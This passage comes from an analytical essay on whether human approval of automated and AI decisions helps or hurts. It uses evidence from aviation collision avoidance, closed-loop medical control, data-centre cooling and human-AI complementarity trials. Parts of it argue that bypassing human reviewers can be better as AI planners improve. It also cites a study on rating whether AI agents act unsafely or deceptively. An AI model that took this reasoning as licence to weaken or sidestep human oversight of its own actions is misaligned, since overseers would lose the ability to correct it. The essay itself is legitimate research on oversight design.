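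Calling an incident a "save" means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is easy to accept for the two F-16 pilots who, Popular Science reports, lost consciousness over Nevada in January and July 2020. It is less certain when the pilot was awake and might have pulled up unaided. The laboratory, which helped develop Auto GCAS, estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these deaths. A list of saves cannot confirm that estimate because it leaves out the crashes that still happened.

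Air forces evidently value the automatic ground collision avoidance system. After an F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan's military wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff to ask for faster work on it, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

### False alarms and good reasons to disobey

Pilots sometimes ignore TCAS advisories because nothing is wrong. About 65% of the first advisories in the EUROCONTROL study were instructions to level off. These typically occur when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another is flying 1,000 feet beyond it. TCAS projects the aircraft's current movement and doesn't account for the plan to level off. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, note that these advisories can occur even when controllers have separated the aircraft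 correctly.

Londner and Moss cite an American analysis in which 51% of advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet in altitude, and 12% came while aircraft were approaching parallel runways. In their own sample, pilots responded to 45% of advisories on parallel approaches and 62% elsewhere. They responded to only 7% of the advisories on parallel approaches that required them to reverse direction, which nearly always meant climbing instead of descending. Obeying would have meant abandoning the landing, often because of an aircraft the crew could see. Many of these refusals were surely correct, so counting them as failures understates pilots' performance.

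But pilots may not be using this freedom where it does the least harm. Londner and Moss applied their response rates to nearly four million simulated encounters, chosen to be dangerous. The estimated collision risk was higher when each encounter had its own response rate than when they used one average rate for all climb and descend advisories. The average had overstated how often pilots respond in the encounters where responding helps most. (The rates themselves came from mostly safe encounters, so pilots in real danger might respond more often than the simulation assumed.)

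Fewer false alarms would give pilots less reason to doubt the real ones. Airbus has a second function to prevent false alarms. When an aircraft close to its target altitude gets a traffic alert, the function reduces its vertical speed so that a level-off advisory isn't needed.

Relying on a pilot can also lead to more false alarms, because TCAS has to issue advisories early enough for a human to respond. SESAR simulated advisories that came three seconds later than usual, with an autopilot that responded after two seconds. The number of aircraft receiving advisories fell by 7%, and the risk ratio was still 60% lower than in the reference case.

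Delaying an advisory can make an encounter more dangerous, though. In one simulated encounter, TCAS with its usual timing issued an instruction to descend, and the aircraft passed 1,200 feet apart. With the later timing, it issued an instruction to climb across the other aircraft's path. The other aircraft then began to climb too, and they passed 50 feet apart even though the autopilot flew the advisory promptly.

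### Planners with more than a few moves

TCAS and Auto GCAS each choose from a handful of manoeuvres to avoid one clearly defined danger. Widening the task even slightly makes it harder. A companion system for avoiding other fighters has nine possible manoeuvres, and engineers who set out to combine it with Auto GCAS had to decide which system takes priority, since pulling up to avoid the ground could cause a mid-air collision. Burns pointed out that a heavily loaded transport aircraft might do better to turn away from a mountain than to climb over it.

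An AI planner for a power grid chooses from a million switch combinations instead of nine manoeuvres, and a bad choice may not cause damage until hours later. Engineers can simulate millions of encounters between two aircraft and count the near collisions, but they have no similarly complete way to test a planner that must handle faults nobody has thought of. Grid operators may have minutes or hours to respond, so the five-second problem does not necessarily apply to them.

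The aviation data also mainly measure how much safety people lose by not acting on a machine's advice when that advice is usually good. The radar studies did not identify advisories that would have caused a collision, so they cannot show how often a pilot prevented one by refusing. An autopilot that follows every advisory will also follow the bad ones. For TCAS, the simulations suggest that the safety gained by following every advisory far outweighs this risk. For a planner with an unknown error rate, nobody can make that comparison until someone has measured how often the planner is wrong and how often its operators notice.

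## The cost of human approval in continuous control: medicine and cooling plants

A patient's blood pressure can need correcting several times a minute during surgery, whereas a pilot may go nine years between collision-avoidance advisories. If a person has to approve each blood pressure correction, most will never happen because nobody has time to approve that many.

Hospitals have run the most useful trials. Most of the systems tested are conventional controllers rather than learned planners, but the trials show what happens when a person has to make or approve each adjustment.

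### Why small corrections matter

One of the earliest automatic blood-pressure controllers was very simple. Baykuziyev, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure*, describe a system from 1977 that gave a patient a drug to lower dangerously high pressure. It read the pressure every two seconds and set the pump by a formula:

infusion rate = K₁ + K₂ × error

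The error is the difference between the actual and desired pressure. K₂ determines how strongly the pump reacts to it. K₁ is the rate that would hold the pressure at its target, and the controller nudged K₁ up or down after each reading.

A reading every two seconds allows 1,800 corrections an hour. Most would be tiny, and skipping one would do no harm. Skipping nearly all of them does, because the pressure keeps drifting in the meantime. If it drifts steadily, and each correction removes the error that was present when someone measured it, then

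largest error = rate of drift × (time between corrections + delay before each one takes effect)

Suppose a patient's pressure falls by 1 millimetre of mercury (mmHg) per minute, and staff want to keep it within 5 mmHg of a target.

| Time between corrections | Delay for approval | Largest error | Time outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | None | 0.2 mmHg | 0% |
| 9 minutes | None | 9 mmHg | 44% |
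| 9 minutes | 1 minute | 10 mmHg | 56% |

The delay does some harm in this example, but the long gap between corrections does much more.

A nurse who can only return every nine minutes may make bigger corrections to compensate. Raising the pressure to 4.5 mmHg above the target would let it fall to 4.5 below by the next visit without leaving the range. But if the pressure starts to rise instead, it leaves the range after 30 seconds and is 13.5 mmHg above the target when the nurse comes back.

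Approving a recommendation is also only part of the work. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* (Avital, Snider and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes decision support from "provider-in-loop" systems. With decision support, a person may have to type in measurements or adjust the pump by hand. In a provider-in-loop system, the equipment does everything once a person approves. Switching from decision support to provider-in-loop systems would save a lot of effort and still leave the decision to a person, but both depend on someone noticing that a recommendation has arrived.

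### Ventilator advice that nurses could ignore

Weaning patients off a ventilator means reducing its support as they recover. Too little support leaves them short of oxygen, and too much can damage their lungs. The BEACON Caresystem fits a mathematical model to each patient's lungs and circulation and simulates the effect of different ventilator settings. It recommends the best compromise but cannot change the settings itself.

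Vizcaychipi, Karbing and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of decision support to wean patients from mechanical ventilation*, tested it against usual care in British intensive care units. Bedside nurses used the system, and following its advice was optional. The researchers compared each recommendation with what happened to the settings over the next two hours:

- On 88% of occasions, staff followed the advice.
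- On 9%, they changed nothing.
- On 3%, they moved at least some of the settings in the opposite direction.

The last figure probably overstates how often staff disagreed. When the system recommended changing two settings and a nurse changed only one, the analysis could count that as non-compliance even if the change was in the right direction.

The 88% may overstate how well the arrangement worked, because it includes advice that staff followed almost two hours late. The hospitals also had trained "super-users" and a 24-hour telephone hotline. A hospital without that support might do worse.

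Vizcaychipi and colleagues suggest that staff may not have noticed some of the advice they didn't act on, since the system ran around the clock and the ventilator was not always their priority. They think automatic control might help in such cases. That is reasonable for advice that nobody saw. But the settings also stay the same when a nurse reads a recommendation and decides not to follow it, and in that case automatic control would overrule the nurse.

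Staff still made every change themselves, but the advice led them to adjust the oxygen level more often, a median of 9.6 times a day compared with 4.5 without the system. There were 44 episodes of low blood oxygen with the system and 101 under usual care. Time on the ventilator did not differ significantly (a median of 10.1 days with advice and 9.5 without), but the trial could easily have missed a real difference because the pandemic ended it after 112 of a planned 274 patients.

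Automatic ventilators do not have a consistently better record. Vizcaychipi and colleagues review four trials of SmartCare, a commercial system that adjusts the ventilator itself. Two trials, with 144 and 92 patients, found that it shortened weaning, while the other two, with 102 and 300 patients, found no overall reduction. A different automatic system reduced the mechanical power delivered to the lungs in passively ventilated patients, but not across all patients in the trial, according to *Discrepancies between estimated and geometrically derived mechanical power in invasively ventilated patients*.

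### Automatic control of blood pressure

The differences are much larger for blood pressure, which changes faster. Norepinephrine, a drug that narrows blood vessels, raises blood pressure quickly, and its effect fades quickly too. Staff normally adjust the pump that delivers it by hand. A group of American and European researchers built a controller that adjusts the pump automatically and compared it with manual adjustment in several small randomised trials.

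The study reported in *Computer-assisted Individualized Hemodynamic Management*, led by Alexandre Joosten, took place during surgery. *Control of Postoperative Hypotension Using a Closed-Loop System for Norepinephrine Infusion* (2022) and *Tight control of mean arterial pressure using a closed loop system* each followed patients for two hours in intensive care. The percentages are medians.

| When | Patients | Target pressure | Time in target, automatic | Time in target, manual |
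|---|---|---|---|---|
| During abdominal or orthopaedic surgery | 38 | Within 10 mmHg of the patient's normal pressure | 97.2% | 58.8% |
| After heart surgery | 40 | 65–75 mmHg | 95% | 66% |
| After high-risk abdominal surgery | 53 | 80–90 mmHg | 80% | 42% |

Another trial, *Automated closed-loop versus manually controlled norepinephrine infusion*, included 30 patients having abdominal surgery. Their blood pressure was too low 1.6% of the time under automatic control and 15.4% of the time under manual control.

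After heart surgery, the controller changed the infusion rate 581 times in two hours, or about once every 12 seconds. Nurses changed it 13 times, or about once every nine minutes. If a nurse had to approve the controller's changes and spent only five seconds on each, approval would take 48 minutes of the two hours. After a few dozen approvals, the nurse would probably click without reading, as the testers of Claude Code did.

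These trials do not measure how much requiring human approval worsens control, because the manual groups were treated without computer advice about norepinephrine. Part of the gap may come from the controller's better calculations, which a nurse could also have used. The people who ran the trials had also developed the controller. In Joosten's trial, Joosten supervised the computer in every automatic case, while anaesthetists not involved in the study treated the manual group.

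Divided attention probably explains some of the gap too. Baykuziyev and colleagues describe an experiment on pigs in which doctors only had to manage blood pressure. An automatic system prevented low pressure about as well as the doctors did and let the pressure go too high less often, but the experiment used too few animals to show that the system's control was more precise overall.

Performance also depends on the algorithm. *Performance of closed-loop resuscitation of haemorrhagic shock* (Libert, Chenegros and colleagues, 2018) compared a physician with two automatic algorithms in giving fluid to rats that had lost blood. The rats' blood pressure was in the target range 76.8% of the time with the physician, and 64.6% and 80.9% of the time with the algorithms. Neither algorithm differed reliably from the physician.

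More frequent dosing isn't always better either. In a trial of 214 women having caesareans, which Baykuziyev and colleagues also review, one automatic system continuously infused a drug to keep blood pressure up, while another gave the drug in separate doses. The separate doses controlled blood pressure more precisely and used less of the drug. Blood pressure was measured only once a minute, so the continuous system may have had little new information to justify adjusting the drug more often.

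Better blood pressure control should matter to patients, since an earlier large trial found that keeping pressure close to the patient's normal level during surgery reduced organ damage afterwards. But the trials of the automatic controller were too small to show such a benefit. In Joosten's trial, 8 of 19 patients in the automatic group had minor complications, compared with 11 of 19 in the manual group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

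The trials were also too small to show how often rare failures occur. The controller had no technical faults in Joosten's trial, but a controller that failed in one operation in seven would still have about a 5% chance of no failures in 19 operations. A blood clot in the measuring line, for example, can make the pressure look lower than it is. A controller acting on that reading would give more norepinephrine to a patient who did not need it. A nurse might notice that the patient looked well and check the line. Automatic control removes some of that protection unless an alarm replaces it.

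### Two insulin trials that look comparable

Insulin seems to offer the missing comparison, since researchers have tested both an AI that recommends doses and a controller that delivers them. Ying, Fan and colleagues tested the AI adviser in three Shanghai hospitals (*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, 2025). It read each patient's records and recommended doses for the next 24 hours. Physicians reviewed and confirmed the doses on their morning rounds, adopting 752 of 760 recommendations (98.9%).

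In *Fully closed-loop insulin delivery in inpatients receiving nutritional support* (Boughton, Bally and colleagues, 2019), the controller calculated a new infusion rate every 12 minutes and sent it to an insulin pump without anyone approving the individual doses. Fixed rules capped the rate and stopped the insulin when glucose fell to 4.2 mmol/L or was dropping quickly. If the glucose sensor stopped working for 30 minutes, the pump returned to a preset rate.

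| | AI advice | Automatic delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 149 with type 2 diabetes, on specialist wards | 43 receiving food through a tube or into a vein |
| Glucose readings used | Finger-prick tests before meals and at bedtime | Continuous sensor |
| Compared with | Senior diabetes physicians | Usual ward care |
| Target range | 3.9–10.0 mmol/L | 5.6–10.0 mmol/L |
| Time in range with the system | 76.4% | 68.4% |
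| Time in range in the comparison group | 73.6% | 36.4% |

Automatic delivery gained 32 percentage points over its comparison group, and advice gained about 3. The difference of about 29 points can't be attributed to human approval alone, because the trials also differ in almost every other respect.

The adviser's trial compared it with physicians who each had more than ten years' experience in the specialty. The trial was designed to show that the adviser was not much worse than the physicians, and it did. The controller was compared with ordinary ward teams, who were treating patients whose feeding could stop without warning if a tube came out. Even patients under the diabetes specialists' care had their glucose reviewed only every one or two days.

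The trials also use different target ranges, so a glucose level of 5 mmol/L counts as in range only in the Shanghai trial. This is another reason why comparing 76.4% with 68.4% doesn't show that advice works better.

The controller also had better information because it received readings from a continuous sensor, while the adviser and the physicians in Shanghai relied on a few finger-prick tests a day. The Shanghai patients also wore continuous sensors, but only so that the researchers could measure the results. Letting the adviser control a pump would have helped little if it still received glucose readings only at mealtimes. A physician with a continuous sensor and better advice could have adjusted doses more often and still made the final decision.

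Refusals cannot have made treatment much worse for the Shanghai patients, since physicians rejected only eight recommendations. If requiring approval did make treatment much worse, the reason must have been that physicians decided only once a day. Most of the ten physicians who completed a questionnaire said the system saved time, so approving its recommendations was not much of a burden at that pace.

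In a newer trial, *Perioperative Fully Closed-loop Versus Usual Care Glucose Management in Adults*, Krutkyte, Goerg and colleagues (2026) studied patients having major abdominal surgery. The trial will not settle the question because they too compared automatic insulin delivery with usual care rather than with advice on insulin delivery.

### Running one algorithm both ways

The difference between automatic and manual care has two parts:

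**automatic − manual = (advised − manual) + (automatic − advised)**

Each word stands for the result of that kind of care, such as the percentage of time in the target range. The first bracket is the gain from giving people good advice. The second is the further gain from no longer requiring them to approve the advice and carry it out, which is the cost of human approval. The blood-pressure trials measured only the left side. The cost of approval would be zero if all of their gain came from better calculations, and would equal the whole gain if advice had not helped the nurses at all.

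The ventilator trial suggests that advice alone has some effect, since it roughly doubled the number of oxygen adjustments. To measure the effect of requiring approval, researchers would have to give similar patients the same algorithm and sensors, and randomly choose whether staff had to approve the algorithm's actions. A third group, in which staff approved each action with one click, would separate the effect of having to decide from the effect of having to turn the dials.

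No trial in patients appears to have done this, although the technology exists. Avital and colleagues found ten systems for controlling intravenous fluids and note that the algorithms for advice and automatic control can be virtually the same. One product, Acumen AFM, began as an automatic system but was sold as an advisory system. Joosten's trial used it to recommend fluids alongside the automatic norepinephrine pump. Acumen AFM's core algorithm was the same as that of the group's earlier automatic system, so if staff had accepted every recommendation, the treatment would have been identical apart from short delays.

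In the closest experiment, *Closed-loop- and decision-assist-guided fluid therapy of human hemorrhage* (2017), researchers removed some blood from seven healthy volunteers on three separate visits and replaced the lost volume with fluid. They used a fixed formula on one visit, computer advice on another and automatic control on the other.

All three methods restored the target blood pressure within an hour. The formula used 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, advice used 5.6 and automatic control used 4.2. Most of the reduction in fluid therefore came with advice, while a human was still deciding. Automatic control also left less excess fluid outside the blood vessels. With seven people, the difference between 5.6 and 4.2 could be chance, and it measures the effect of requiring human approval only if advice and automatic control used the same algorithm. The volunteers also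 had a research team's full attention, which a patient on a busy ward would not have.

Avital and colleagues write that regulators generally consider decision support safer and easier to approve than automatic control, but that it reduces staff's mental workload less and its users follow the treatment plan less closely.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Cooling a data centre involves the same kind of repeated adjustment, and in the 2010s Google moved from using AI for advice to letting it control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the change. From 2016, an AI recommended settings, which operators checked and applied themselves. The operators learned from the recommendations, for example that spreading the cooling load over more machines saved energy. But they said that carrying them out took too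 much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without making the changes by hand.

The 2018 system controlled the cooling plant directly. Every five minutes it collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chose the one predicted to use the least energy within its safety constraints. The local control system then checked the instructions before carrying them out. Operators set the limits and could switch the AI off at any time, which returned the plant to its conventional rules.

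The system made a decision every five minutes, or up to 288 a day. Operators could hardly have reviewed and carried out that many, but they could set limits on what the AI could do.

When direct control began, the plant used 12% less energy for a given amount of cooling than it had before. Nine months later, it used about 30% less than the original amount.

This rise does not show what the AI gained from acting directly, because it had the same authority throughout the nine months. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more data, which fits the growth in training examples from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million over the same period. More data could also have improved the recommendations of an AI that only advised.

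Direct control, which no longer required operators to approve each action, may have helped indirectly by letting the AI try more settings and learn from the results. But Google kept the system within a narrower range of operating conditions for safety and accepted smaller energy savings in return.

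## The cost of rejecting good recommendations

Delay does little harm when an operator has a whole afternoon to consider a switching plan, but the operator can still make the outcome worse by rejecting a good plan. The operator's review should be judged by whether the operator and the planner together get more decisions right than the planner would alone.

### When overriding an AI pays

*Complementarity* means that a person and an AI working together do better than either would alone. Many trials use an easier standard and compare people who have an AI with people who don't. A team can pass that test and still do worse than the AI by itself.

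Suppose an AI planner handles 1,000 cases and gets 920 right. A reviewer sees all the answers and overrides 100 of them. The other 900 stand, so only the overrides can change the score:

**team's correct decisions = AI's correct decisions + errors corrected − errors introduced**

When the reviewer overrides the AI, they may replace a wrong answer with a right one or a right answer with a wrong one. The team therefore makes fewer errors than the AI alone only if the overrides correct more errors than they introduce.

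| How the reviewer chooses the 100 overrides | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Team's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (on average) | 8 | 92 | 836 |
| With some skill | 40 | 60 | 900 |
| Just well enough | 51 | 49 | 922 |
| As well as possible | 80 | 20 | 980 |

Getting 51 overrides right out of 100 is harder than calling a coin toss, because the AI made only 80 errors. The reviewer has to find 64% of them while rejecting only about 5% of the 920 correct answers. The reviewer in the second row finds half of the AI's errors and still makes the result worse.

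In the table, every override counts as either a correction or a new error. That works for yes-or-no questions, but a grid operator who rejects a bad switching plan still has to find a good one, and the override is not a correction if the replacement is also bad.

In general, let *p* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *r*, as before, the share of good recommendations that the reviewer rejects. The team beats the AI if

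**(1 − p)c > pr**

If every mistake does the same harm and delay does none, recommendation is better than direct execution, under the earlier inequality, only when the reviewer is sufficiently more likely to correct a wrong answer than to reject a right one. When the AI is right 92% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 11.5 times as likely. When it is right 99% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely.

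Complementarity also requires the team to beat the person. The team does so if the person gains more right answers than they lose by switching to the AI's view. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for complementarity, provided that the team always keeps an answer the person and the AI agree on. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the condition on overrides is enough.

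### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the standard meta-analysis of how often teams meet this condition. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured how well the person and the AI performed alone and together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

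The results are Hedges' *g* values, which express the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, when the person is better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI is better alone | −0.54 |

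The AI usually helped the person, but on average the more accurate of the two would have done better alone. Neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment that used the same interface and the same kind of participants for several tasks. In two of them, the AI was right 73% of the time. People sorting images of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own 73%. People who are good at a task are probably also good at telling when to trust the AI, which would explain the difference, but the experiment didn't test this.

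The results behind these averages vary widely, and the experiments predate today's models, but newer data show the same split. Campagner and colleagues analysed seven sets of decisions in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three sets, clinicians with the AI outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI alone. The clinicians alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI in those three sets, while the AI was more accurate in the other four.

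In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used the same order of events with a language model. They gave 46 physicians written multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each physician answered 16, saw the AI's answer with extracts from its sources, and could then change their own. The table compares their results with those from three of Campagner and colleagues' datasets. The counts of corrected and introduced errors are calculated from the published figures.

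| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | AI errors corrected | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin disease, written questions | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% | 31 | 67 |
| Knee injuries, MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Bowel lesions, video clips | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |
| Spinal fractures, X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |

In the skin disease study, AI assistance raised physicians' accuracy by almost 12 percentage points, but their final answers were still about 5 points less accurate than the AI's own. They corrected 34% of the AI's errors but replaced 10% of its correct answers. The first rate was a little over 3 times the second, and it needed to be more than 7 times the second for the physicians to match the AI's accuracy.

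That AI used Llama-4 Scout, a model whose weights anyone can download, because a hospital could run it on its own computers. A stronger model, GPT-5, answered 93.0% of a larger set of such questions correctly with the same search system, which would have raised the required ratio to about 13.

### Doctors with language models

Results are broadly similar for harder diagnostic problems. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The physicians scored a median of 74% with conventional resources and 76% when they could also use GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

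In the trial by Everett and colleagues described earlier, physicians worked on the same real-patient cases with a version of GPT-4 customised for collaboration. Physicians who used it scored 82% to 85%, which was not significantly different from the 87% the AI scored alone, so better design may have closed most of the gap. But these physicians were also more used to AI, as only 8% had never tried generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

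A third trial, which tested patient management rather than diagnosis, found that physicians scored higher with GPT-4 but took longer. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews all three trials, notes that adding a physician did not automatically improve on the AI's performance.

Written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, so results from real patients deserve more weight. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) included 76 cases from a hospital emergency department. At triage, when least was known about each patient, the model named the correct diagnosis or something close to it in 67.1% of cases, against 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians, according to epocrates. This compares the model with physicians and doesn't test them working together. The model also worked only from health records, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world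 test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), and those records contain what hospital staff have already noticed and written down.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the largest trial in live care, which took place in 2025 at 16 Penda Health clinics in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without an AI that checked their records and raised alerts. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, and the difference was not significant after adjustment.

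An expert panel then reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts. It rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Even if all 42 pieces of bad advice were among the 232 they ignored, the officers also ignored 190 pieces that the panel had not rated unsafe or inappropriate. The panel thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

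The officers may have known things that the panel didn't, such as that a patient couldn't afford a test. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so ignoring most of this advice apparently did little short-term harm. But ignoring advice can matter a great deal in a single case. iAfrica reports that two patients died during an earlier study of the same AI, and that reviewers thought their deaths might have been prevented if staff had followed its alerts.

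### What people add

Human overrides still have value. In the study of bowel lesions, clinicians using a real diagnostic tool corrected nearly three AI errors for every error they introduced.

A person is most useful when they know something that the AI doesn't. Psychologists call these "broken leg" cases, after an example of Paul Meehl's. A formula may correctly predict that someone goes to the cinema every week, but an observer who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Similarly, a grid operator who knows that a repair crew is working on a line can have good reason to overrule a planner that doesn't, even if the planner is better at choosing switches.

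Medical AI often lacks information that physicians have. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a chatbot that interviewed patients at a clinic but could not see their health records. Its management plans were about as good overall as those of the clinic's physicians, but the physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. Connecting the AI to the records would presumably remove part of the physicians' advantage, so a designer should ask which facts only the human decision-maker will have once the system is finished.

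People can also catch reasoning errors. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians revised their answers after reading an AI's suggestions. They added mostly useful tests and treatments and made very few harmful changes. One physician rejected advice to start a patient on levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before a test had confirmed the diagnosis, but accepted other suggestions. Defenders of human review hope for overrides like this, in which a person uses most of the advice and refuses the dangerous part. Nobody knows how common they are in working systems, because an accident that an override prevented leaves no record.

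Unusual cases are a weaker argument for human review than they seem, because a case that is hard for the AI may also be hard for people. The AI in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave good advice overall but did worse in complex cases, where one would want a doctor to step in. But without its advice, the doctors' decisions in those cases varied widely and were often poor.

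The best evidence that people can improve on an AI's judgements comes from tasks in overseeing AI. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements on 3,957 items, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. Groups of three paid raters, deciding by vote, were right 62.5% of the time, and the AI was right 65.3% of the time. But the raters were right and the AI was wrong on 12.7% of all the items, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time. The highest possible accuracy was also greater for people paired with an AI than for two different AI models, because the two models made more of the same mistakes.

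Almost none of that potential was realized in practice. When raters could see three possible answers from the AI, they were right on only 20.6% of the items it got wrong, compared with 36.7% without help. Shi and colleagues also tried 260 setups for choosing between the raters' answers and the AI's after the fact, mostly by comparing how confident each was. Even the best rule for each setup scored on average 0.3 points lower than the better source alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 0.4 points in a similar test with GPT-5-mini, which was about as confident when wrong as when right.

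### What average accuracy hides

All these comparisons count mistakes equally, however serious they are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients need emergency care. An AI that sends 10 of those 20 home but handles everyone else correctly is right 99% of the time. A doctor who recognises all 20 emergencies but orders unnecessary tests for 50 other patients is right only 95% of the time, but most people would still choose the doctor.

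The AI in this example is realistic. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that a study in *Nature Medicine* found that ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for the public, did not send users to an emergency department in 52% of the cases that clinicians thought required it. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared how models and physicians judged whether patients could look after themselves or needed a visit or other medical resources. Most models were about as accurate as the physicians, but the physicians stayed close to the ideal of causing little harm while recommending little unnecessary care. Several models advised self-care much less often than the physicians did.

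One way to allow for severity is to divide the number of errors a reviewer introduces by the number they correct. In the skin disease study, that is 67 divided by 31, or about 2.2, so human review would have been worthwhile if correcting one of the AI's errors prevented more than 2.2 times as much harm as introducing a new one caused. In a control room, the ratio of harms could easily be higher than 2.2 if a bad switching plan can start a blackout and rejecting a good one only means paying a power station to change its output. When the power system is already in trouble, the two kinds of error may do similar harm, and a reviewer who lowers average accuracy probably makes things worse.

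Rare disasters are hard to include in this calculation because they hardly ever occur in trials. The Kenyan trial enrolled 9,691 patients, but there were only 31 deaths and hospital admissions among the patients analysed, 14 with the AI and 17 without. Those numbers are too small to show whether the AI makes serious harm somewhat more or less likely.

### Test scores and working sites

An AI's test score may also be a poor guide to *p* in a particular hospital or control room. GPT-5 without the search system correctly answered 92.7% of the established skin disease questions, but only 77.1% of questions drawn from case reports published after its training. The second set required written answers instead of a choice from a list, so the drop doesn't come entirely from unfamiliar cases. Even so, the drop is large enough to change whether a reviewer is worth having.

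The way researchers select questions can also make a system look better than it is. Chanda and colleagues scored their system only on the questions for which it judged it had found enough source material, fewer than half of the total. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a clinic can't turn away patients because the system has found too little material on their cases.

Written cases also come with the relevant facts already collected. In a clinic someone has to ask the right questions and examine the patient, and in a control room someone has to notice that a meter is faulty. In the Kenyan trial, the AI improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans without measurably improving patients' health. A grid company should therefore expect a planner to score differently on the real network than on simulated faults, and should measure *p*, *c* and *r* on the real network. It can do this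 by having the planner make recommendations that operators don't see, recording what the operators decide, and comparing both with what later proved right.

### Better planners make harder mistakes

Generalist doctors were already less accurate than AI on many written cases, and the gap is growing. In October 2026, Microsoft announced a diagnostic tool that was more than twice as accurate as generalists on complex cases (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*).

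*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that a person and an AI together can outperform either one alone only over a limited range of AI ability. Above that range, it is better to bypass the person, and a weak AI can do more harm than good by misleading people. The range narrows as their information overlaps more, so as planners improve, a reviewer who sees only the planner's data becomes redundant sooner than one who has other sources.

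A stronger planner makes fewer errors, and those that remain are likely to be harder to spot, because its developers will have fixed the obvious ones first. Suppose 50 of the planner's 80 errors were obvious and 30 were subtle, and its reviewer corrects 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. A new version removes most of the obvious errors. The reviewer is as skilled as before and rejects the same share of good recommendations.

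| Per 1,000 cases | Old planner | New planner |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 50 | 10 |
| Subtle errors | 30 | 20 |
| Planner's correct decisions | 920 | 970 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 51 | 13 |
| Errors the reviewer introduces | 49 | 52 |
| Team's correct decisions | 922 | 931 |

The reviewer now corrects 43% of the planner's errors, down from 64%. The team has improved slightly, but it gets 39 fewer decisions right than the planner would alone. Human review is now worthwhile only if correcting an error prevents at least four times as much harm as introducing one causes.

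Real reviewers may do worse than this, since people also miss more errors when errors are rare. The new planner may propose good plans that no operator would have thought of, and these can look like mistakes. Its wrong answers may also come with more convincing support. In the skin disease study, physicians who had the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's sources supported its wrong answer. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which answers came with convincing sources, but a planner that can always find a plausible reason would make this kind of error more common.

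The reviewer could respond by overriding much less often, and only when they know a specific fact that the planner lacks. If they overrode ten of 1,000 recommendations and were right eight times, the team would make 976 correct decisions, more than the new planner would make alone. The reviewer would correct fewer errors than before, and the gain would come almost entirely from rejecting fewer good recommendations.

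## Partial authority and the pressure to grant it

A reviewer who should override only about ten recommendations in 1,000 does not need to approve the other 990 one at a time. Designers can let the planner take some actions itself and leave the reviewer only the decisions where a person helps. These designs differ mainly in what happens when the reviewer does not respond, since the reviewer may agree, be unsure or be away.

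### Five ways to share the final decision

| Arrangement | If the person is silent | Premise of the safety argument it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Nothing happens | None on paper, though frequent requests leave too little time to judge each one |
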